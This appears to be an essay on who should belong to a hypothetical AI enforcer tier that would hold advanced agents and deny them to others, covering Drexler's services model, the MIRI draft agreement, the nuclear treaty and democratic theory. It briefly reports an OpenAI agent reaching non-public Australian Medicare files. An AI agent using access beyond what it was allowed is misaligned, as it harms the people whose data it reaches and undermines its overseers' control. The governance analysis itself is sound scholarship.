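# Choosing and Legitimating the Members of an AI Enforcer Tier

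## What an AI enforcer tier is and what choosing its members involves

An AI enforcer tier is a small group of states, agencies or firms that would hold advanced AI agents and deny them to everyone else. No such group exists, but the idea comes up in discussions of how people could live safely alongside very capable AI. If a single badly built or badly used system could do harm on a world scale, somebody would have to be able to stop it, and whoever could would hold great power over everyone else. That raises the questions of who should belong to the group and what would give it the right to rule people outside it.

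An AI agent is a system that pursues goals over many steps and acts in the world with little human direction, such as one with a standing instruction to raise a company's share price and freedom to decide how. An AI service, such as a translation program, performs a bounded task on request and has no continuing goals. The tier's members are the states, agencies or firms inside it. Excluded states have no place in the tier but must obey the denial.

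### Services, agents and a step Drexler did not take

The contrast between services and agents owes much to K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that AI is progressing through the gradual automation of research, rather than through one machine that rewrites its own code, becomes better than people at nearly everything, and pursues its own goals. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing training methods and testing the results, and engineers can automate these piece by piece. AI then speeds up AI development without any single system having to improve itself. Once the whole process can produce a new service for any task people ask for, it is as general as the imagined machine. Drexler called this prospect comprehensive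 AI services. The process can also produce agents, but in a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, he said that agents are "not central, they are products".

Drexler saw safety advantages in this arrangement. Developers can test components separately, limit what each one knows, and set independent systems to check one another's work. A system built for a bounded task also has little use for extra resources or its own survival. He expected demand for the riskier kind of agent to be weak, because armies and companies want specific tasks done and services can do them.

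Drexler judged that somebody will probably build the agents "unless actively prevented", because many people want to create a general artificial mind for its own sake. Services that can design any AI system can also design a dangerous one, which makes such systems easier to build.

Drexler proposed preparing defences before dangerous agents appeared. Designers with superintelligent-level services would run contests between simulated attackers and defenders, with rules that favoured the attackers. They would then deploy security systems with far greater resources than any attacker could muster. Surveillance would set reliable upper limits on what untrusted actors could physically do, and security measures would block the remaining threats. Drexler described these as impartial, genuinely defensive services and noted that they need not be agents with open-ended goals.

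Drexler's discussion of security does not propose an enforcer tier. It gives no group an exclusive right to agents and names no body to run the defences. He says the scheme raises questions about physical enforcement and constitutional order that he does not try to answer, and he regards automated AI research as compatible with either strong or weak centralisation. The idea of a privileged group comes from later discussion.

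The addition is understandable, because Drexler's plan needs a period in which the defences are built while no dangerous agent is at large. If the services that can build the defences can also build the agents, that period might be very short, and somebody would have to hold the agents back during construction. Somebody would also have to operate the surveillance and security measures.

But adding an enforcer tier changes the plan a good deal. Drexler takes the word "superpower" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for a capability that substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Drexler argues that in a well-prepared world, superintelligence alone would not give anyone a superpower. An enforcer tier would deliberately give its members one. Drexler also doubts that anyone could put a single well-meaning AI in charge of the world without provoking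 powerful actors to strike first. The same doubt applies to a few states that tried to set themselves up as enforcers.

### What the enforcers would have to do

Enforcers would first have to find forbidden agents. Training the largest AI systems takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and both leave traces. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that tracking computing power and energy use could do much to make international inspection workable. But they thought stopping superintelligence altogether would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

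Detection also requires defining which systems are prohibited, and Drexler sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. A system that handles a company's purchasing for a month on one instruction has a bounded task, like a service, but acts on its own, like an agent. An inspector needs a rule for deciding whether it may run. Whoever writes that rule has power over the excluded states, because it determines how much they give up.

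A second job is cutting off chips and access to computing. A few governments have leverage here. Chesterman (2026), a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, observes in the review essay *Architecture Without an Architect* that a small number of firms in a small number of jurisdictions control the main chokepoints, which are computing power, cloud services, and model development and deployment. American export controls on advanced semiconductors have shown that one state can restrict what others can build, but also how much such a policy depends on who governs that state. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights (the numerical parameters) of certain advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept and adapted the controls on chips. If the tier relied on one member's domestic law to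 cut off access, an election could end the restrictions.

If cutting off supplies fails, enforcers would have to intervene directly by shutting down a data centre, disabling a running system or, at the extreme, using force against a state that shelters one. Drexler expects that good preparation and well-designed security would allow milder interventions, while crude security would need harsh ones or tight limits on everyone's physical resources.

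Last, the enforcers would hold their own agents for defence, on the argument that only an agent could match the speed and persistence of a hostile agent. This is the most doubtful item on the list. Drexler thinks people can hand fast tactical responses to AI systems while keeping strategic choices for themselves, and that security services can do the defensive work. If he is right, enforcers could police a ban that applied to them as well, and the case for a privileged group holding agents would be much weaker. If agents turn out to be clearly better at defence than such services, the members would need them, but would then face the security dilemma, in which arms that one side acquires for defence look like a threat to everyone else. Other countries would have reason to worry, because an agent able to find and disable a hidden rival on their territory could disable other things there too.

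### Who holds, who enforces and who governs

Holding agents, enforcing the denial and governing the enforcers are separate powers, and one body need not have all three. Governing the enforcers means writing their rules, checking how they use their systems and, if necessary, removing them.

OpenAI's 2023 proposals show how such a division might look, with separate roles for builders, inspectors and the public, though they stop well short of an enforcer tier. Altman and his co-authors suggested that major governments might set up a joint project that many existing development efforts would join. The alternative was an agreed limit on how fast capabilities could grow each year. An international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, would inspect and audit every effort above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, and could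 restrict deployment. People around the world would decide democratically on the outer bounds for AI systems. The public's role is the weak point, because Altman and his co-authors conceded that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for it.

The argument for dividing these roles is that a body which holds the agents, polices everyone else and judges its own conduct answers to nobody. Drexler makes a related argument about AI development in general, that dividing complementary capabilities among organisations could make them more transparent to one another and more interdependent, while concentrating those capabilities would make central control easier.

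Division can also leave the governing body able only to make statements. Chesterman recounts that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed to making their digital legislation comply with international law, but only "called on" technology companies, which make many of the most important decisions about advanced AI, to respect human rights. He reports a similar pattern in the long talks on autonomous weapons, where the states most able to deploy such weapons tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. The members of an enforcer tier would be in much the same position, because they would be asked to submit to a body weaker than themselves.

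A governing body would also need to understand the systems it governs, but its members might have none of their own. Drexler's account offers a partial remedy. If independent AI services can review and attack the work of other systems, the body could examine the enforcers' agents without having any itself, though the enforcers would still need to give it access.

### Candidate bodies and criteria

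Four kinds of body are the usual candidates. A coalition of leading AI states would hold the agents itself and enforce the denial with its own laws, chips and forces. An international agency set up by treaty, modeled on the IAEA, would act for its member states through its own staff. In a developer consortium, the companies that build the most advanced systems would work under common rules. A mixed body would divide its seats or votes among several kinds of member, or award them on more than one basis.

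None of these is close to existing. Chesterman writes that there are many proposals modelled on the IAEA, the European physics laboratory CERN and the UN's climate panel, but that when governments discussed the matter at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, they had no interest in anything ambitious and there was little money for it.

Choosing a kind of body does not settle who gets a seat. Two states might agree on an international agency and disagree completely about which countries should run it. For that they need a criterion, and four are in play:

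- The capability criterion picks members for their AI systems, chips, expertise or power to enforce.
- The representation criterion picks members so that the people affected have a voice through them.
- The safety-record criterion picks members for the care they have shown in building, securing and using AI.
- The consent criterion admits only members authorised by the states that will have to obey them.

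The criteria can conflict. The companies with the most capable systems represent only their owners, and a state may have a spotless safety record because it has never built anything dangerous. Choosing a mixed body to satisfy several criteria at once requires deciding how much each should count.

### What legitimacy means here

Legitimacy has a normative and a sociological sense. An institution has normative legitimacy when it has the right to rule, meaning the right to make rules for others and to back them with coercion. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane use this sense when they propose a standard for global institutions. An institution has sociological legitimacy when the people subject to it believe it has that right. People might believe an enforcer tier had the right to rule when it didn't, if it controlled what they knew about AI, and they might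 doubt the right of a scrupulously fair tier if they lived in a country where people have long memories of rule by outsiders.

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), a study of the European Union, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation, when decisions reflect the will of the people they govern. Output legitimacy comes from results, when decisions solve problems those people share. An enforcer tier could claim the right to rule either because the excluded states had a say in setting it up or because it keeps everyone safe.

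Safety is the tier's whole purpose, but outsiders would struggle to check any claim that its results justify its authority. If no dangerous agent appears, the enforcers may have prevented one, or nobody may have been about to build one. Much of the evidence would probably be secret. Chesterman describes a small existing example of this secrecy. In 2026 the Trump administration, worried about cybersecurity, arranged for the government to examine advanced models before release. The scheme was voluntary, and its benchmarking process was classified.

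Others can also easily copy a justification based on claims of good results. Some international lawyers defended NATO's 1999 intervention over Kosovo as "illegal but legitimate", and Chesterman notes that Russia later cited their arguments for its annexation of Crimea and its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If an enforcer tier justified itself by outcomes alone, any state strong enough to set up a rival could use the same argument.

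A body in which every government had a say might be fair but too slow to stop an agent that was already running, and a single failure could defeat the body's purpose.

These difficulties are more serious for an enforcer tier than for an ordinary international club, which outsiders can usually ignore. A UN advisory body, for which Chesterman was principal researcher, estimated in 2024 that only seven states, the members of the G7, were party to all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI, while about a hundred states were party to none. Most global rule-making on AI is non-binding, so the states left out can carry on much as before. An enforcer tier would inspect outsiders' data centres, cut off their chips and perhaps use force on their territory, whether or not they had joined.

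The excluded states would also give up agents while the members kept them, much as in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the best-known two-tier regime. How much they lost would depend on whether Drexler is right that services can do nearly everything that agents can. If he is, a state without agents loses little, provided that the members share the services, and the terms of that sharing become part of the bargain. If agents are much better, the members gain an economic and military lead that may keep growing, since Drexler himself allows that accelerating progress on proprietary tools could open wide gaps between the leader and everyone else. Governments would have to decide whether to accept exclusion before they knew which was true.

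## The case for choosing by capability: the leading AI states

Choosing members by capability would give the seats to the United States and China, and perhaps a few others. Governments already come closer to following this criterion than any other, and it has a long history, because powerful states have often claimed a special role in keeping the peace.

### Why the strong would have to be members

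A halt to AI development that left out the United States or China would not restrain the developers that matter most, at least at first. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, have estimated how quickly others would catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if only the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough figures based on the gaps between models in 2025, but the case for including both countries holds even if they are badly off.

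The leading AI states also have leverage over other countries. The United States can withhold chips, and China can offer or refuse access to its market and technology. A league of small states could forbid agents on its own territory, but it would have little to withhold from anyone else. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions in reserve. A small group can also decide faster than a large one.

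There is also a moral argument that the states whose companies create the danger should take on the burden of containing it. On this view, a seat in the tier is primarily a responsibility, though it is also a privilege.

These arguments show that the leading AI states must obey the rules, but not that they alone should make them. The European Union could not work if Germany ignored its laws, yet Germany does not write them alone. Defenders of the criterion usually answer that a government able to build powerful agents by itself will give up that freedom only in return for control over whoever polices it. That is plausible, given how little the best-armed states have conceded in the talks on autonomous weapons that Chesterman describes. Other states might therefore accept a strong state's terms, but its bargaining power does not give it a right to rule. Strong states might also settle for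 less than exclusive control. A veto over decisions that bind the United States would protect it without giving it power over what Brazil may do.

### Great powers and their responsibilities

The best-known theory that treats power as a kind of office comes from Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977) he argued that great powers help keep order among states that have no government above them. He defined a great power as one of two or more states of comparable standing, with military strength of the first rank. Other states must also recognise that it has special rights and duties, and its own leaders and people must accept them. Great powers claim a say in every question that affects the peace of the whole system, and in return they are supposed to adjust their own policies to help manage it. Bull did not count Napoleonic France or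 Nazi Germany as great powers, because they had the strength but not the recognised role.

Bull thought great powers kept order partly by managing their relations with one another, through crisis control and limits on war, and partly by using their greater power over other states. An AI enforcer tier would do both, for example by running a hotline between Washington and Beijing for AI accidents and by cutting off a third country's chips.

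Bull's theory only partly supports the capability criterion, because strength makes a state a candidate but other states must also accept it in the role. He also warned that great powers cannot set out their whole special position in formal rules, because doing so would cause more antagonism than the international order could bear. An enforcer tier would have to do this, because its rules must state who may hold agents and who may not. Bull expected great powers to lose their standing if they were conspicuously disorderly or met none of the demands for just change. In a 1980 essay, he asked whether the United States and the Soviet Union had become "the great irresponsibles".

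Mlada Bukovansky, Ian Clark and colleagues developed the idea in *Special Responsibilities* (2012), a study of the American role in nuclear weapons, climate change and global finance. They argue that states turn to special responsibilities when neither formal equality nor raw power can settle who should do what about a shared problem. A state's capabilities help to explain why others look to it, but those others must accept the allocation, and they continue to argue about its terms. The role also makes the state answerable, because it gives others a standard for judging whether the state has failed. Capability has a smaller role here than the criterion needs, because it identifies the states from which others may demand more but does not entitle any state to appoint itself.

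The international lawyer Gerry Simpson is more sceptical of the whole tradition. In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004) he uses the term "legalised hegemony" for an order in which other states recognise the superior position of a small elite, and that position becomes a legal privilege. He traces it from the Congress of Vienna in 1815 to the founding of the United Nations in 1945, with its permanent members of the Security Council. He argues that lawyers could keep speaking of sovereign equality throughout this period because the phrase has several meanings. States have formal equality when courts treat their rights alike, legislative equality when they share in making the rules that bind them, and existential equality when they may exist and choose their own form of government. Legalised hegemony leaves formal equality in place but removes much of legislative equality.

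An enforcer tier could do the same. Its treaty might begin by affirming sovereign equality and give every state the same access to a disputes panel, while two governments decided which machines anyone could build. A country that built an agent anyway would fall into Simpson's other category, the outlaw state, which the great powers put partly beyond the law's protection. One reply to Simpson is that the smaller states signed in 1945, despite their complaints about the veto, because they preferred an unequal organisation to none. That is a real defence of legalised hegemony, but it depends on consent, which the capability criterion was meant to do without.

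### Two proposals for a core group

The November 2025 MIRI draft follows the criterion furthest. Its leading states would not quite form an enforcer tier, because they would have to obey the ban they enforced. Nobody could develop superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Governments would outlaw any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps engineers count to measure a run's size. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, could reach the lower threshold in about a week. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used roughly four times the upper threshold.

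An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern all this. It would oversee a technical body and appoint its head, approve inspections demanded at short notice, set policy and adopt the budget, which the council's members would fund. The council would need consensus for any new step, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. It could choose other parties to join its discussions without a vote.

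This would give the two governments a great deal of power over everyone else. A French company that wanted to train a mid-sized language model would need written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors, who would be present at its data centre. States that stayed out of the agreement could not own chips or factories that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The coalition would aim its export controls mainly at these states, and could go on to impose sanctions and disrupt their projects by other means.

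Scher and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the council small. They want decision-making power to match "the underlying geopolitical realities", since no agreement is viable without both countries. They also want the agreement to adapt quickly, which is easier when fewer parties have to approve a change. They expect that other states with significant power, or with specific leverage over AI development, may be added, but they decline to name them and leave membership to negotiation "based on relative negotiation advantages".

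The speed argument is weaker than it looks, because the two members distrust each other and each has a veto. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both members approved it. A quarrel over trade or Taiwan could therefore freeze the rules while AI methods kept improving. A larger council that decided by majority might act faster. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the council on the IAEA's board of governors, but that board has thirty-five members, only some of whom hold seats for being the most advanced in nuclear technology.

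Taiwan is the first hard case for choosing members by capability. It makes most of the world's AI chips, so it would rank near the top on any test that counts chips. Scher and colleagues do not propose a seat for it, but suggest that it could declare itself bound by the rules and accept inspections, much as it allows IAEA inspections without being a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That may be the only diplomatic solution, given China's claim to the island, but it would leave Taiwan, a leader in the relevant capability, under rules it had no part in making.

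Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) make a looser proposal in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo led from Oxford University and written with researchers from China, Europe and North America. They recommend splitting the international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, into two tracks. A core group in Track 1 would handle the governance of the most advanced AI, choose the hosts and set the main agenda. Track 2 would discuss AI in the public interest with a wider set of countries, invited by the host or the core group. The leading AI companies would join Track 1, as observers if governments wanted to keep membership for states.

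The memo offers four possible entry criteria for Track 1: a country's AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over the developers of state-of-the-art AI, its concentration of expert talent, and its existing or developing regulation. Velasco and colleagues join the criteria with "and/or" and want them reviewed periodically. They name sixteen potential members. Seven are European: the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Britain. The others are the United States, Canada, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and the United Arab Emirates.

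The "and/or" leaves wide discretion over who is on the list. The list has no African or Latin American country, although Britain had invited Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile to Bletchley. It includes the European Union and five of its members, among them Spain, but not Israel. Regulation presumably helps to explain the European places, since the EU has an AI law but few frontier developers. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that deciding who counts as "AI-leading" is not straightforward, and that a select group would be more efficient but would be seen as less legitimate. Their table of options lists computing power as a possible criterion, followed by a question mark.

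A summit's invitation list can be vague because the states left out lose only a place in a discussion, but a body that could shut down data centres would need a better reason for admitting Spain and refusing Israel.

### What the leading states had agreed by late 2026

China and the United States, the two leading AI states, moved slightly closer to each other in the autumn of 2026. In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In mid-November, the US government-funded broadcaster VOA (2026) reported that the emergency mechanism was not yet operational and that communication still relied on direct contact between senior officials.

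Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This closely resembles the MIRI council in form, since two governments would set limits between themselves. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster NPR, notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them, or how they would apply.

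Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) In the same report, Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Three days before the summit, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says the agreement would not change the contest for AI supremacy.

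The two states best able to enforce a denial had not agreed on one, and each still saw the other as the main danger. This weakens the claim that capability leads to enforcement. Defenders of choosing by capability can fairly reply that two rivals have to begin somewhere, and that a regime without them would have achieved even less.

The United States has meanwhile built a second grouping, which does not include China. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, joins partners along the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The text reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) commits the signatories to treat the safeguarding of sensitive technologies and critical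 infrastructure as "a shared endeavor". Sensitive technologies are those whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors would give a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The signatories also plan working groups on subjects including supply chains, security hubs and resilience.

This is a form of denial, but it aims to keep technology from adversaries and does not forbid anyone to build agents. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative, stated its purpose openly in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank: "we must ensure American-led systems are the global default". Membership depends on trust, alliance and a useful place in the supply chain. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, by Bean, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in the wider group after a June summit. Bean reports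 that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

Predictably, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security. China has its own interest in saying so, but the objection would be just as strong from a country that Washington and Beijing jointly excluded.

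These three groupings all have some connection to AI capability, and they agree on very little.

| Grouping | Members | Basis for membership | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council (Scher and colleagues) | United States, China | Being the leading AI powers | Taiwan, the Netherlands |
| Track 1 (Velasco and colleagues) | Fifteen countries and the EU | Capability, jurisdiction over developers, talent or regulation | Taiwan, Israel |
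| San Francisco Declaration | United States and nine partners | Supply chain and alliance | China, Taiwan, the Netherlands |

The only state on all three lists is the United States. The lists differ partly because a summit, a ban and a supply-chain pact need different members. But the disagreement also suggests that which states are "the most capable" depends largely on which capabilities one chooses to count.

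### The line drawn at 1 January 1967

The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned capability into a legal category. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. China first tested a weapon in October 1964, little more than two years before the cutoff. All other countries could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states and had to forgo nuclear weapons.

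The test had two advantages. A nuclear explosion is a single physical event that other governments can detect and that is hard to fake, so no committee had to judge who qualified. The cutoff date was also already in the past when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so a government that wanted nuclear status could no longer do anything to get it.

For the same reason, the category was closed for good. India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, seven years too late to qualify, and has never joined the treaty. After India tested weapons again in 1998, Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to the prime minister, published "Against Nuclear Apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs*. He objected that the treaty divided the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, and that its indefinite extension in 1995 had permanently legitimised the arsenals of the five. He asked why deterrence should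 not work for India if it worked for Western countries. By calling this arrangement apartheid, he implied that the five held their privilege by a status that others could not acquire, whatever they did.

Defenders of the treaty can say that any line has to fall somewhere, and that a sixth or tenth nuclear-weapon state would have made the world more dangerous whether or not its claim was fair. They can also point out that the treaty has 191 parties, so most governments accepted the inferior category. The 1967 capability test determined which states were in that category, but they accepted it partly because the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology and, in Article VI, committed all parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Many non-nuclear states have since complained that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their commitments.

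An AI tier might have less room for error than the nuclear order. Scher and colleagues credit the nuclear treaty with keeping down the number of nuclear states, while noting that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea got the bomb anyway. The world has lived with those four, but on the MIRI view it could not live with even one state that built a superintelligence. On that view, a resentful outsider with skilled engineers would be a much greater problem than India was for the nuclear order. That gives the tier's founders a reason to avoid a membership test that permanently excludes a capable country.

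### How would anyone measure it?

No AI event resembles a nuclear test. A government would have to choose among several measures, and each produces a different ranking.

Computing power is the easiest part of AI capability to count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders and colleagues, compiled data on about 500 machines and found about 75 per cent of their total performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The data covered only a minority of the world's capacity. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing power in the dataset, so a state's score depends partly on what firms decide to build and where. Governments can interfere with those decisions. On the day he announced the joint guardrails, Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carried that out, the United States could lower the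 rank of the United Arab Emirates or India, and one member of the tier would be controlling who else could qualify.

The United States and China are much closer in the quality of their best models than in computing power, where the United States was ahead by five to one. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared the top American and Chinese models on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The American lead fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. But leaderboards measure what the public likes in a chatbot, and that is little evidence of whether a country could find a hidden agent and stop it.

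Talent is even harder to assign to a country because researchers move, so the ranking depends on whether one counts where they trained or where they work. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked authors at a leading AI conference, found that 47 per cent of top researchers in 2022 took their first degrees in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China.

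Choosing by control of chokepoints would admit states that rank low on the other measures. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan has a leading general-purpose model. If the tier enforces mainly by cutting off supply, these two have a stronger claim to membership than Britain or India. Choosing by military and intelligence reach would produce a different list and might admit Russia, which is in none of the three groupings above.

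The measures still agree on the United States and China, so the uncertainty is largely about the lower places. If capability is the only criterion, this is the best reason to prefer a council of two to a council of ten. But the two countries cannot cut off the supply of advanced chips without Taiwanese and Dutch cooperation, which weakens the case for a council of two.

The rankings also change quickly. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by about a factor of three each year, so after three years a developer would need about one twenty-seventh as much. If founders admitted every state able to train a model as good as today's best, they might start with two members and have many more states qualify before the end of the decade. If they admitted only the top few, they would have to expel members as others overtook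 them, and a state that holds powerful agents would be hard to expel.

Awarding seats by score would also make the scores less reliable. A government near the cutoff would have reason to exaggerate its capabilities, perhaps by training its systems to do well on the chosen tests, while one that wanted to avoid inspection would have reason to hide what its systems can do. Nuclear programmes have the same problem, but they can end in a test explosion that other states can detect.

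### Racing for a seat

If being capable gets a state into the tier, states outside it have a reason to become capable first. Suppose that a government believes an extra programme would raise its chance of admission by *p*, at a cost of *C*. The programme is worthwhile if

*p* × (value of being inside − value of being outside) > *C*.

Members of an enforcer tier would benefit greatly, because they would hold agents that nobody else could have. Outsiders might gain little or even end up worse off, since they would face inspections and lose chips. So the incentive to race could be much stronger than it was under the nuclear treaty. It would also come at the worst time, while governments were still negotiating the ban and the most dangerous systems were within reach.

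Hurrying would compromise safety, among other things. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build a powerful AI first, where each team can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger can increase when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a clear reason to cut corners. The model is simple, and its prize is winning the race outright rather than gaining one of several seats. Still, a capability criterion would need official rankings, and publishing them would show every government exactly how far it was from qualifying.

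The MIRI draft has a similar problem. If council seats depend on negotiating advantages at the start of the talks, a state that wants a seat has an incentive to arrive with as much AI as it can. Scher and colleagues also suggest phasing the agreement in, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, because governments are not ready for the full version. That is sensible diplomacy, but a slow start would give states more time to strengthen their claims to a seat.

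Each term in the inequality suggests a remedy. Founders could copy the nuclear treaty and set a cutoff date that has already passed, which would reduce *p* to zero. India's case shows that this can create a lasting grievance in a country able to act on it. A past date also does not remove every hope of reward, since in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their trade restrictions although it had never given up its weapons. Founders could instead rely on capabilities that take decades to acquire, such as ASML's, which would raise *C*. They could also make staying outside the tier better by sharing AI services, which would help most if Drexler is right about how much services can do.

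Some defenders could reasonably argue that the prospect of a seat would add little to the race between the United States and China, which are already building the most powerful systems they can for commercial and military reasons. The argument is weaker for countries such as France, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which have money and engineers but might otherwise have settled for using other people's models. The prospect of a seat could lead them to build their own, and each new developer adds another place where something could go wrong.

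The remaining way to weaken the incentive to race is to make membership less attractive. The MIRI draft partly does this by applying the ban to council members, who would gain control over the rules but no superintelligence of their own. This gives up the privilege that defines an enforcer tier, and it would work only if the enforcers could do their job without agents that everyone else lacked.

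## The case for choosing by representation of the people affected

A ban on AI agents would apply in every country, including the great majority that have no advanced AI of their own. Supporters of the representation criterion argue that people in those countries should have a say in who enforces the ban and how. They rely on the all-affected principle from democratic theory, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it.

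### From affected interests to a voice for everyone

The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle its best-known modern defence in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007). He started from the problem of deciding who the voters are, which democrats often skip. A group cannot settle this by voting, because it would first have to know who could take part in that vote, so it needs some other basis for including people.

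The usual grounds for deciding who votes together are territory, nationality and shared history. Goodin thinks these make sense mainly as rough substitutes for shared interests. People who live close together constantly affect one another's lives, so it is reasonable for them to make decisions together. But if that is why neighbours should vote together, it is also a reason to include anyone else whose interests the decision affects, wherever they live.

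Goodin counts as affected everyone whom any possible outcome of a decision could affect. Counting only the people whom the actual outcome affects would be circular, because the result of the vote would determine who had been entitled to take part in it. He gives the example of a British vote on sending 5 per cent of the country's GDP to its former African colonies. If the British voted no, nothing would change in Africa, so Africans would have had no claim to vote. Goodin accepts that his definition would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything, and he treats this as an argument for something close to a worldwide electorate. Where that is not feasible, he suggests second-best remedies, such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

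A worldwide electorate sounds absurd for a town's parking rules, but it fits a worldwide ban on agents rather well. Applied to the enforcer tier, the argument runs like this:

1. People whose interests a decision could affect should have a say in it.
2. A rule that denies agents to everyone outside the tier affects everyone's interests. It limits what they may build and use, opens their data centres to inspection, and helps determine how safe they are from a hostile agent.
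3. The choice of enforcers is part of the same decision, because different enforcers would read and apply the rule differently.
4. So everyone should have a say in both the rule and the choice of enforcers.
5. Eight billion people cannot negotiate directly, so the enforcers must be their representatives or answer to them.

Two events in 2026 support the second step. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the American government ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal, though a government review later found that it had not accessed sensitive personal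 data. People abroad can be harmed by losing access to AI or by a failure to contain it, and they had no vote in either case.

Being affected by a decision does not always entitle a person to a vote on it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice matters to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. A state with advanced AI might claim a similar right to decide alone, since its companies built the agents and may choose whom to share them with. That argument is reasonable for sharing, but an enforcer tier would also stop other countries from building agents themselves, which is more like the woman forbidding the men she rejects to marry anyone else.

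Some theorists prefer a narrower principle, under which people need a say only in rules that coerce them. Arash Abizadeh applied it to immigration in "Democratic Theory and Border Coercion" (2008), arguing that a state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so the state must justify them to both. David Miller replied that closing a border is not coercion, because it stops people from doing one thing and leaves their other options open. On Miller's view, a refusal to export chips might not require giving foreigners a say, but shutting down a data centre abroad surely would. An enforcer tier would probably do both, so it would owe outsiders a say even under the narrower principle.

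### Weighting votes by stakes

When votes are equal, someone barely affected by a decision has as much power over it as someone whose livelihood depends on it. In "Democracy and Proportionality" (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue instead that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how much better or worse off it could make them.

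Part of the appeal is mathematical. Suppose people must choose between a ban on agents and no ban, and let *uᵢ* stand for how well person *i* would fare under each option. The person's stake is the size of the difference:

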